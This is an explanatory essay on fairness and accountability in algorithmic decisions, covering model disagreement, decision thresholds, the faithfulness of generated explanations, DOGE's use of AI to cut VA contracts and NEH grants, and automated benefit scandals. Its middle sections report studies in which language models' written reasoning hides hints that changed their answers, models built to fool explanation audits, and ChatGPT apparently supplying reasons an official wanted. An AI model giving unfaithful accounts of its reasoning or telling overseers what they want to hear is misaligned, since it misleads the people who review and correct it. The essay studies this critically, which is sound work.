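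Two yes-or-no models can disagree about someone only if one of them is wrong. So if the best model is wrong about a share R of people and a rival's error rate is at most ε higher, they can disagree about at most 2R + ε of people. With a one-point difference in error rates, the limit is 61% of people if the best model is wrong about 30%, but 5% if it is wrong about 2%. The limit is therefore highest for outcomes that are hard to predict, such as reoffending. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites evidence that such disagreement affects people from minority groups more than others.

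When a lender refuses a loan based on one model's score, it usually presents the refusal as a finding about the applicant. That finding is hard to defend to someone whom an equally good model would have accepted. Leaving a decision to chance is not always unfair, since someone has to break ties, and a lottery among equally qualified people can be fair. Chance also affects human decisions, as job applicants have always depended on which recruiter happened to open their file.

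Deployers can measure how much similarly accurate models conflict about each person, as *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes, which would show whose predictions are least secure. For RisCanvi, the researchers propose giving each prisoner the lowest risk level that any of the competing models assigns, and found this effective at resolving the disagreement. The rule gives prisoners the benefit of the doubt, but it misses some who will reoffend. It would not work for an employer with 100 jobs, who cannot hire every applicant selected by at least one model.

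Arbitrary decisions do more harm when many deployers share one model. Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision does not necessarily wrong the person, but that a system applying the same arbitrary rule across a whole sector can exclude someone from that sector. Suppose ten employers each mistakenly reject 20% of suitable applicants. The chance that all ten reject the same suitable applicant is about one in ten million if their mistakes are independent, but one in five if they all use the same model and cut-off.

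Both cases have the same number of mistaken rejections, so counting errors would not reveal the difference. A shared model could still be the better choice if it made far fewer mistakes than ten separate ones, but its mistakes would fall on the same people every time. Creel and Hellman suggest adding some randomness to break the pattern. People may resist this, since they often dislike having chance decide important matters.

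### Illegitimate criteria and hidden value choices

An employer could have a fair, stable and very accurate model and still use it to predict something that should not decide who gets hired. Suppose it correctly predicts that an applicant with a disabled child will need more leave. If employers may reject applicants for that reason, parents of disabled children will struggle to find work anywhere, however well they do the job. The employer can object that ignoring the prediction costs money, which colleagues or customers will end up paying. Many protections for disabled people and parents also cost money, and societies that adopt them have decided to share that cost.

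The harder cases involve facts that are relevant but that a person cannot change. RisCanvi combines 20 fixed facts, such as a prisoner's age when they first offended, with 23 that can change, such as education. A prison has a legitimate interest in both, but prisoners have little reason to try to make progress if it barely changes their score. The researchers therefore constrained the new models so that rehabilitation can never raise the predicted risk. This constraint would be worth having even if it made the predictions somewhat less accurate.

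Many other value choices look like technical settings. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, lists several: need becomes a predicted cost, merit becomes a score, and opportunity becomes a threshold. A threshold even has an implied moral exchange rate. Suppose that detaining a harmless person does harm H and releasing someone who then offends does harm K. For a defendant whose chance of offending is p, detention does less expected harm when (1 − p)H is smaller than pK, which means when

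p > H/(H + K)

A court that detains everyone whose estimated risk is above 0.5 treats wrongful detention and wrongful release as equally bad. If it thinks wrongful detention is four times as bad, it should set the cut-off at 0.8. A data scientist who leaves the software's default of 0.5 in place makes a decision that belongs to legislators or judges.

Developers can fairly reply that judges have always applied such thresholds without stating them, and that a number is at least open to debate. But that only helps if the deployer publishes the number and someone accountable chooses it. In the Ofqual case, the most important value choice was to keep national results close to those of earlier years, and ministers made it openly, months before results day. Few students could have worked out what it would mean for their own grades, because Ofqual did not publish the full method until that day.

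### Should institutions predict people's futures at all?

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose that organisations which draw high-risk conclusions about people should have to explain in advance why the data are an acceptable basis for the conclusion, why the conclusion is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and whether the data and methods are accurate and reliable. The person affected could then challenge an unreasonable conclusion. The forecast about the father's leave would meet the requirement for reliability but not the one for acceptability.

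Critics can object that the proposal does not settle disagreements about what is "acceptable", but it does require the organisation to argue its case before it acts. Mukundan and colleagues add that an organisation should be able to cite the benefits of an inference only to the extent that it has evidence for the inference.

*Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), by Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, criticizes the use of machine learning to predict individuals' futures and make decisions about them on that basis. The researchers examined eight consequential uses, including the prediction of reoffending, and found that the same objections applied to each. These include poor proxies, changes in the population, the limits of prediction, and the difficulty of contesting a claim about something that has not happened yet. The researchers doubt that redesign can remove these problems, and they would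 require developers to show that a system is not harmful before anyone uses it.

The main reply is that people also make predictions, and often worse ones. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared New York City judges' bail decisions with a model's. It estimated that using the model could have reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without any rise in missed court dates, the main outcome the model predicted. The researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the exact figure is uncertain, but even a much smaller reduction would spare many people time in jail. Human decisions also face the conflict between fairness measures. When the government went back to teachers' grades in 2020, it also brought back the differences between generous and strict schools that Ofqual had tried to remove.

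This reply is persuasive when someone has to predict. A judge deciding on bail must consider what the defendant will do, and refusing to use a better forecast would leave more people in jail for no benefit. The reply is much weaker when the institution could assess what a person can do now. Ofqual had originally advised holding socially distanced exams. An employer can set a work-sample test, so evidence that software predicts better than a recruiter does not show that the employer should rely on either one's predictions.

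## Do the reasons a system gives show how it decided?

Wachter and Mittelstadt want people to be able to challenge unreasonable inferences, but people can do that only if they know what was inferred. Software can now give reasons with every decision. A woman who is refused a loan may receive a well-written paragraph about her debts, and every statement in it may be true even though something else was the deciding factor.

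### Faithful and merely plausible explanations

An explanation is *faithful* if it names the factors that actually produced the output. A merely plausible explanation gives reasons that would make sense of the output, whether or not they contributed to it. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) break faithfulness into testable conditions. The stated reasons have to affect the answer, so if replacing a reason with its opposite leaves the answer unchanged, that reason was irrelevant. The answer has to depend on the stated reasons and not on hidden factors. The explanation also has to include every critical factor, though not every step of the computation.

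A faithful explanation can still describe bad reasoning. Hiring software might treat short stays in past jobs as a sign of laziness and reject applicants for it. If its explanation gives that reason, the explanation is faithful, but the decision is still unsound.

Testers usually measure faithfulness without looking inside the system, by changing one factor in a case and running it again with everything else the same. If the decision changes, the factor mattered, and the tester checks whether the stated reasons mention it. Suppose that removing a career break from 100 rejected CVs turns 40 of the rejections into interviews. If the original reasons mentioned the break in 10 of those 40 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 60 cases are excluded because removing the break did not change the decision. The test can only detect factors that the tester thinks of changing.

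### Tests on language models

Many language models write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, which researchers call a *chain of thought*. In a 2023 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice examples in which the correct option was always in the same position. The models then often chose that position for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

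In 2025 Anthropic, which develops Claude, ran a larger test on reasoning models, which are trained to write much longer chains of thought. It added six kinds of hint to exam questions, such as an answer suggested by the user or one hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that included it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

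In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The rate at which the reasoning disclosed the hint's influence in these cases ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also depended on the kind of hint, and was only 53.9% when the hint was the user's opinion.

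Much of what the models disclosed was in text that users may never see. Young searched for words related to the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. A word search cannot show whether a model used a hint or considered and dismissed it, so *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) treats the appearance of such words as separate from faithfulness. Even so, the gap matters for any deployer that shows only the final answer to staff or applicants.

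These rates are rough. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and Barez and colleagues cite a warning that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness. An explanation may omit a hint and still describe the rest of the reasoning correctly. Stronger models have also appeared since Young's test. But the rates vary so widely between models that a deployer cannot assume its own model would do well, and even the best of the 12 left out the hint's influence in one case in ten.

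Researchers who can examine a model's internal workings find gaps between its explanations and how it reached its answers that the outside test would miss. Barez and colleagues describe a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with a remembered pattern for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The sum was right and the explanation made sense, so a reader would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

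Written reasoning can still help people monitor a model, as several researchers argue. Any mention of an improper factor is a good reason to investigate, though the absence of one proves little. Many researchers nonetheless rely on the written reasoning. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought methods and estimated that 21.7% made central claims that depended on the reasoning being faithful. Of the 35 papers on medical AI, 14 did so.

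### Explaining one loan decision

Most credit scoring models produce only a number, so banks have to derive an explanation from the model. A *feature attribution* divides the score among the factors behind it, and a *counterfactual explanation* describes a change that would have reversed the decision. Suppose a bank uses the formula

score = 50 + income − 2 × debt − 15 (if the applicant lives in a listed postcode)

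with income and debt in thousands of pounds, and lends to anyone who scores at least 60. An applicant earns £30,000, owes £12,000 and lives in a listed postcode. Her score is 50 + 30 − 24 − 15 = 41, so the bank refuses her.

To work out how much each factor contributed to her score, the bank has to compare her with other applicants. With a formula this simple, each factor's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between her value and the average for those applicants. Her debt is £4,000 above the average for all applicants, so it contributes −2 × 4 = −8. The table also shows the contributions if the bank compares her only with applicants from listed postcodes.

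| | Applicant | Average, all applicants | Contribution | Average, listed postcodes | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | £30,000 | £36,000 | −6 | £32,000 | −2 |
| Debt | £12,000 | £8,000 | −8 | £9,000 | −6 |
| Listed postcode | Yes | 20% | −12 | 100% | 0 |
| Score | 41 | 67 | −26 | 49 | −8 |

Both sets of contributions are correct. Her postcode counted against her more than any other factor when she was compared with all applicants, but it made no difference when she was compared with her neighbours, because they all live in listed postcodes too. A bank that wanted to hide the role of the postcode could choose the comparison with neighbours and report that debt was the main reason.

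Decisions are also harder to explain when factors interact. If a formula deducted 20 points only from people with both a low income and a listed postcode, a calculation that added income first would attribute all 20 points to the postcode, and one that added the postcode first would attribute them to income. A common method, *Shapley values*, averages over every possible order and assigns 10 points to each factor. This convention is reasonable, but it does not show that neither factor alone would have led to a deduction.

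For the counterfactual explanation, the bank looks for a change that would have raised her score by 19 points. It could tell her, "You would have been approved if your debt had been £9,500 lower." This is true, and it gives her something to aim for. But an applicant with the same income and debt who lived outside the listed postcodes would have needed to owe only £2,000 less. Her postcode therefore affects her score as much as £7,500 of debt would, and the letter leaves this out. The bank could have chosen many other true statements of this kind, such as one about income or one that combined a move with a smaller debt.

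Neither explanation shows whether the bank should use postcodes at all, or whether paying off the debt would make her a safer borrower. The counterfactual also holds only for the current formula. If she spends two years paying off £9,500 and the bank changes its model in the meantime, it may refuse her again.

Developers can also build a model so that explanation methods give misleading results. To explain a complicated model, software often feeds it thousands of slightly altered copies of a case and records how the output changes. Many of these copies look unlike any real person. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), named after two popular explanation methods, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues used this weakness to build models that based their predictions on race for real records but switched to a harmless factor when the input looked artificial. The explanations often pointed to the harmless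 factor. An auditor should test such a model on realistic cases that the developer did not choose.

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

In 2025 the US government used computer-generated reasons to help choose which contracts to cancel. An executive order in February had given agencies 30 days to review their contracts. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for military veterans, the job went to Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of government or health care. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump had created to cut spending. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained Lavingia's code and reported in June that he had finished a first version on his second day.

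The program gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters (about 2,500 words) of each contract. It instructed the model to label a contract "munchable", meaning fit to cancel, unless the contract directly supported patient care. The instructions did not explain which services a hospital needs to care for patients, or which contracts the law requires. ProPublica's separate analysis of the prompts found that Lavingia's only corrections for past errors were for cases where the model had flagged too few contracts.

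The model flagged more than 2,000 contracts and gave a reason for each. Nearly every reason included some form of the phrase "direct patient care", and a third included the claim that VA staff could do the work themselves. It flagged internet services because they were several steps removed from clinical care. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000 and the correct figures were available in public databases.

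One contract paid for the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model marked every field of information about the contract as "not found" but still recommended cancelling it, calling it munchable "without evidence that it involves essential medical procedures or direct clinical support". This reason may well have accurately described how the model reached its answer. Under its instructions, a contract counted as unnecessary unless the text showed otherwise, and the model had found no useful text. Anyone who read the reason carefully would have seen that the decision had no basis.

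It is unknown how many contracts the VA cancelled because of the tool. ProPublica identified at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research. Democrats on a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled VA contracts in all, ProPublica reported, but many may have been unrelated to the tool. Two senators asked the agency's inspector general to investigate.

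Lavingia said that VA employees reviewed every contract before the agency cancelled it, and the VA said there were multiple reviews. According to a VA press release quoted by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs, specialist staff could stop a cancellation they thought would harm veterans. Some staff described a much weaker check. One recalled having a few hours to defend a contract, and an internal email limited justifications to 255 characters. Those accounts date from before Lavingia's tool, so they don't show how staff handled its list.

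### The humanities grants

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) examined a similar case in much more detail. It described how DOGE staff chose the more than 1,400 grants they terminated in April 2025. The grants came from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds research, archives and public history.

NEH staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and similar topics, which the new administration opposed. Justin Fox of DOGE wanted to find more grants to cut among those staff had rated "not applicable". For each one, he pasted a short description from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no, followed by an explanation, in less than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted it.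 Neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh looked at the grant applications.

The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, so the printed explanation could not have helped produce the answer. Some explanations also didn't support the answer. For example, ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as DEI, but its explanation just restated the description and added "#DEI". The judge suspected that ChatGPT was giving whatever reasons Fox seemed to want. The judge may be right, but nobody tested this by running the same descriptions with a neutral question.

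Other explanations suggested how ChatGPT had decided. It flagged a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans on the grounds that the series aimed to recognise their contributions. It did not flag a project in which veterans and residents of West Texas would discuss war literature, on the grounds that the project "focuses on veterans". The projects also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of race, but the judge concluded that race was the reason for the different treatment.

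The court found hundreds of explanations that relied on race, sex or another protected trait. Given the results of the hint tests, a generated explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer. But Fox, asked in testimony about a documentary on the Colfax Massacre, in which a white mob killed Black citizens in 1873, agreed with ChatGPT that the documentary was DEI because it focused on "a singular race". When an official adopts a generated reason, it becomes the official's reason too, however the model arrived at it.

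The grantees never saw these explanations. Their letters, which DOGE staff wrote, stated that the grants no longer served the agency's priorities and did not comply with their terms, although nobody had found that any particular grantee had broken those terms. The staff typed in the signature of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, without telling him about ChatGPT. McDonald had asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but Fox and Cavanaugh refused.

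On 7 May 2026 the court ruled that the terminations violated freedom of speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The judge wrote that the use of AI "neither excuses presumptively unconstitutional conduct" nor permits the government to engage in it, according to the law firm Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*. The court permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations, and the NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. The process used staff ratings and keyword searches as well as ChatGPT, and the terminations would have been unlawful even if ChatGPT had not been used.

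### Why public law requires reasons

Particular laws may require a private lender to explain a refusal to the customer, but public bodies have a more general duty to justify what they do. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) traces the American version of this duty to the expert agencies that Congress began to create in 1887. Agencies needed expertise to regulate railways and, later, air pollution, but this expertise made their decisions hard for courts, Congress and the public to understand. The law therefore required agencies to keep records, give reasons and disclose information, so that judges could check their decisions without being experts.

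Caputo notes that when judges do examine the substance of a decision, they often consider whether it was plausible, not whether it was correct. This is a weak check on generated reasons, because a language model can write a plausible justification for each of 1,400 grant terminations without anyone opening a file, whereas an official writing them separately would need to look at every grant, at least briefly.

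US courts judge an agency's decision on the grounds it actually relied on, not on reasons it invents afterwards. In 2019 the Supreme Court applied this rule to a plan to add a citizenship question to the census, and held that agencies must offer "genuine justifications", not contrived ones. Enforcing the rule depends on the record of how the agency decided. In the NEH case, the government at first produced 27 documents, none of which contained the selection criteria or mentioned AI. It handed over about 3,700 more only after the judge ordered it to look again, and these revealed the role of ChatGPT.

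### Making generated reasons checkable

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a *Model and System Dossier* for each AI system they use in official decisions. It would record the system's purpose, its versions, and how the agency evaluated and monitored it. An update that in effect changed the rule the system applies would require a new public process. Courts would defer to agencies because they had audited their systems against set standards, not just because of their expertise. Federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, including 445 that they classed as high-impact, so a check that covers many decisions at once has advantages.

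But a dossier describes a system, and a well-tested system can still give a false reason in a particular case. Agencies could therefore require every generated reason to link to the passage in the file that supports it. The ceiling lift recommendation would have failed this check because there was no passage to cite. For the plastics grant, a reader could have followed the link and seen that the description did not mention diversity. Links show that the file supports a reason, but not that the reason drove the decision, so the applicant's debt in the loan example would still pass.

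Auditors could find out what drove decisions by drawing a random sample of cases, changing one factor at a time and rerunning the system. If the stated reasons omit the decisive factor in 5% of cases, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one such case. The auditors would still have to change the right factor to recognise the omission. They should draw the sample themselves, without warning, because an agency that knew which cases they would examine could prepare better reasons for those cases.

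Even reasons that pass all these checks may be bad. Mukundan and colleagues therefore propose that institutions record in a *Validity Case* the evidence for each claim they rely on, and reconsider the affected decisions if that evidence fails.

Human officials also rationalise, so holding software to a stricter standard may seem unfair. The NEH case supports this objection, because people wrote the misleading termination letters, and McDonald testified that he had been "the final decider", although he had told DOGE by email at the time that the decision was theirs. The rule against invented reasons exists because officials were giving them long before language models existed.

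Still, courts can test an official's account. Lawyers questioned Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald under oath and compared their answers with their emails. Cross-examining ChatGPT would not help, because its account of an earlier answer would be another generated explanation. But an auditor can run the same case through software again with only the applicant's race changed, and can do this thousands of times at little cost. An official would remember the first decision, so nobody can run the same test on a person. It is therefore reasonable to demand better evidence about software than anyone could get about a person. The test requires the deployer to have kept the prompt, the exact version of the model and the file as the model received it.

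## What went wrong when governments automated benefits?

Benefits go to people who may need the next payment to buy food, whereas government contracts and research grants mostly go to organisations, which can usually find a lawyer. A bad rule can affect hundreds of thousands of recipients before a court examines it. Courts or public inquiries have condemned automated benefit systems in Australia, the Netherlands, the US state of Arkansas and South Africa, and only the Dutch one used machine learning. The South African ruling is under appeal.

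### Australia: Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, that used fixed rules to recover overpaid benefits. It compared the earnings people had declared each fortnight while on benefits with the totals their employers had reported to the tax office. If the two differed, the department asked the person to explain. If the person did not reply or could not explain the difference, the software divided the employer's total evenly across the fortnights it covered and used the result to calculate a debt.

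The scheme looked like a faster version of the department's existing reviews. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces the overview from the public inquiry into the scheme, explains that staff used to review about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies. They contacted each person and, if necessary, asked employers for details. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, and the government expected the package that included it to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

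Suppose a benefit pays A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$150. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other 13 in the year. She correctly declares that she has no income while claiming.

| | While working (13 fortnights) | On benefits (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
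| Benefit paid | None claimed | A$600 |
| Benefit due on actual income | A$0 | A$600 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | None claimed | A$175 |
| Supposed overpayment | None | A$425 |

Over 13 fortnights the supposed overpayments add up to a debt of A$5,525, and the department could add a 10% penalty, even though she owes nothing. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but people on benefits often have irregular work. Australian law therefore bases the benefit on actual earnings in each fortnight, so that it helps people when they have little or no money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that averaging was inaccurate and did not comply with the law. Better programming could not have solved this, because software that applied averaging perfectly would still have produced unlawful debts.

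The department also made it hard for people to correct the figures. It asked for details of earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told people to keep payslips for six months. It left the compliance team's phone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online. Only about 40% of people had made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department had good reason to expect to average most people's income. By late January 2017, 76% of those who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging. Some had confirmed their yearly total online because it was right, without any warning that the software would then average it.

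Several checks could have stopped the scheme. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year did not mention averaging and wrongly stated that the way the department assessed income would not change. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while the proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. It cleared the other four people the Royal Commission had referred.

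The Ombudsman examined the software's business rules in 2017 and reported that they accurately captured what the law required. Ministers then cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

People could also appeal to a tribunal, and many won. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the Royal Commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal did not accept debts calculated by averaging. (A minister put the number at 424 in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*.) Another 114 decisions accepted averaging without considering the legal principles that might have made it unlawful. The department corrected the cases it lost and kept averaging everyone else's income. It did not appeal against the rulings of Terry Carney, a tribunal member who found the scheme unlawful five times in 2017. An appeal would have gone to the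 tribunal's higher level, which, unlike the lower level, published its decisions.

The public learned of the false debts soon after the department began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016. By January 2017 the media were covering many demonstrably wrong debts, and there were reports of a suicide. It still took two court cases to end the scheme. In the first, the department recalculated a woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling on income averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and in September 2019 he told it that averaged income could not prove a debt without evidence that the person's earnings had been steady. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. In the second case, the Federal Court also declared that averaged income could not establish a debt.

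According to Justice Beach (2026) in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in debts from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2020 it promised to refund the money and cancel the remaining debts, and that November it settled a class action for a further A$112 million. The Royal Commission later made public documents that supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility.

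The settlement of that claim, which Beach approved in June 2026, provides up to A$475 million in compensation. People who repaid money they did not owe can take a fixed A$1,750, and those who repaid nothing can take A$1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Either group can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may lead to a much larger payment. People who received a letter and supplied their own income details get nothing if the department used those details to calculate the debt. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* reports that Gordon Legal, the law firm that the court appointed to run the settlement, expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027 and to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026)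 reports that about 125,000 people have registered and that the affair has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax office pays childcare benefit in advance, based on an estimate of the parents' costs, and adjusts the amount later. Parents have to pay part of the cost themselves. For years the tax office took the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share had no right to any benefit. From 2013 it also used a machine-learning model, trained on past claims, to score claims for the risk of error. Staff then examined the highest-scoring claims.

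Paying benefits in advance invites fraud, and in 2013 politicians demanded stricter checks when they learned that a Bulgarian gang had exploited Dutch benefits. Staff could not examine every claim, so it made sense to start with the riskiest. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, also supported the strict repayment rule until October 2019.

The rule turned small gaps in paperwork into ruinous debts. Suppose childcare costs €10,000 and the benefit covers 80% of it, so a mother receives €8,000. If she can document only €9,800 of that cost, the benefit should be €7,840 and she should repay €160. Under the rule, she had to repay all €8,000, which is 50 times as much.

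Another fault was that, between 2016 and 2018, the risk model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which does not show whether she paid her childminder. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in 2020 that using nationality this way was unlawful and discriminatory. But the model only selected claims for review, and many families came under suspicion in other ways. In one case, investigators suspected a childminding agency of fraud, and the tax office stopped payments to hundreds of its customers.

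People checked the claims the model selected but did not see why a claim had scored highly. Parents who objected often waited years for an answer, and those who went to court usually lost because the judges accepted the strict rule. In 2017 the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for the agency's customers, and one of the tax office's lawyers reached a similar conclusion in an internal memo, which senior officials did not act on.

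A lawyer for some of the families, two members of parliament and journalists at Trouw and RTL Nieuws gradually uncovered the affair. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" and held the government, parliament and the courts responsible. The government resigned the following month.

The state promised every parent it recognised as a victim at least €30,000 and debt relief. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the state had recognised more than 40,000, so the minimum payments alone exceed €1.2 billion. Many parents are also claiming for further losses, such as homes or businesses, and those claims have moved slowly.

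### Arkansas: home-care hours

Arkansas pays for carers who help disabled and older people on low incomes to live at home. Until 2016, nurses visited each person and used their judgment to recommend weekly hours of care. The state then introduced an algorithm. Nurses still asked questions, but software used some of the answers to place each person in one of about 20 groups, and everyone in a group received the same number of hours. The algorithm followed fixed rules, although researchers had used data on care to design the groups.

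The state had a reasonable argument for the change. Two nurses could recommend different hours for people with the same needs. The classification, which researchers had developed with data from many patients, was meant to give those people the same hours.

But the groups reflected how much care similar people had typically used, not how much each person needed. A small change in the answers could also move someone into a different group and reduce their care by many hours. Some people gained hours, but one woman with cerebral palsy went from 56 hours a week to 32, even though her condition had not improved.

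The nurses could see when the result was wrong but could no longer change it. A federal judge found in 2016 that letters about the cuts did not explain them properly. Like the people appealing, the officials who heard appeals could not easily tell how the software had reached its result.

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represented several of the people affected, uncovered the coding errors during its lawsuits. Nobody reading a single assessment would have noticed either of them. The software vendor had used a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, in most cases too few.

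In May 2018 a state judge struck down the rule that introduced the algorithm, because the state had not properly told the public about the change beforehand. The ruling stopped the cuts but did not decide whether an algorithm may set care hours. In 2019 the state replaced the system with another standardised assessment that used software.

### South Africa: the Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 to support people with no other income during the pandemic. Under rules issued in April 2022, people could apply only online. Software checked applicants' bank accounts for income and government databases for signs that they did not qualify, and in many cases its decision was final. These checks applied fixed criteria, as described in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026),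 by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley.

Automation was attractive because the government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group, too many to interview each month. Bank records also seem more reliable than an applicant's account of her income, and each grant is only R370 (about US$23) a month.

However, a deposit is a poor proxy for income. Gaffley points out that it may be a short-term loan or money the applicant is holding for someone else. If a woman borrows R1,000 to pay for a funeral, the bank check can make her look richer in the month when she is most in need. The grant had 16 million recipients when it began and 5.6 million in 2022. The new rules changed several things at once, so this fall does not show how many people the software wrongly refused. At the appeal hearing, the organisations challenging the rules put the databases' wrongful exclusion rate at 33%,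 according to *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026).

Applicants could appeal, but again only online. The same organisations told the court that 99% of appeals failed. Most of the people who appealed may not have qualified, but if anything close to a third of exclusions were mistaken, far more appeals should have succeeded, unless the people wrongly refused rarely appealed.

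The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants took the government to court in July 2023. In January 2025 the High Court found several of the rules unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. Roberts (2026) reported in *SRD grant system design has ‘ulterior purpose’ to exclude people* that the judge also found the system had an "ulterior purpose" of excluding people. The court ordered the government to accept applications in person, raise the income limit in line with the cost of living and gradually increase the grant.

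The government appealed. At the hearing on 25 August 2026, it warned that the ordered expansion could cost up to R139 billion a year, and a judge asked whether people too poor to buy a phone should have to apply online, according to Damons (2026), in *South Africa*. Cost is a much stronger argument against a larger grant or a higher income limit than against better checks, because people the checks wrongly exclude already qualify under the government's own rules.

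On 25 November, Damons (2026) reported in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the Supreme Court of Appeal had still not ruled, and that the case was also delaying a permanent replacement for the grant. About 8 million people now receive the grant, which the government has extended until March 2028.

### What the four cases share

In each country, the agency could refuse or reclaim a benefit with very little effort, while the person affected needed records, time and often a lawyer to contest the decision. Critics say there is the same imbalance when US health insurers deny claims. Many people gave up or never contested the decision at all, so the agencies could mistake their silence for agreement. In Robodebt, the software calculated a debt when people didn't respond.

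The agencies also had little reason to look for mistakes that saved them money. Paying people too little looked like a success, whereas overpayments would have shown up in the budget. In all four cases, the pressure to change the rule came largely from outside the agency, from journalists, lawyers, campaigners and courts.

The legal faults differed. Robodebt's rule contradicted the law from the beginning. The Dutch repayment rule followed an interpretation that the highest court supported for years, so a lawyer checking the software against the case law would have approved it. Arkansas lost in court because of how it had adopted the algorithm, while South Africa's High Court objected to the rules themselves. Testing the software against its specification would have caught the Arkansas coding errors, but not Robodebt's income averaging or the Dutch demand for repayment of the full benefit.

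Redress also differed. Australia and the Netherlands have promised large sums, many years after the harm. The main Arkansas ruling protected people from further cuts, and South Africa's High Court orders depend on the outcome of the appeal.

These cases are well known because something went badly wrong and somebody proved it, so they do not show how often automated benefit systems fail. Carney, the former tribunal member, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that Australia's later reforms protect individuals better but do little about the more powerful structural causes. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme did address two of the specific failures, recommending that agencies open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts and that the tribunal's successor publish important benefits decisions.

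### Would people have done the same harm?

If the agencies had hired enough staff to apply the same rules at the same speed, most of the harm would still have happened.

| | What staff following the rule would also have done | What automation added |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Averaged a year's income | Counted some earnings twice when employers' names did not match |
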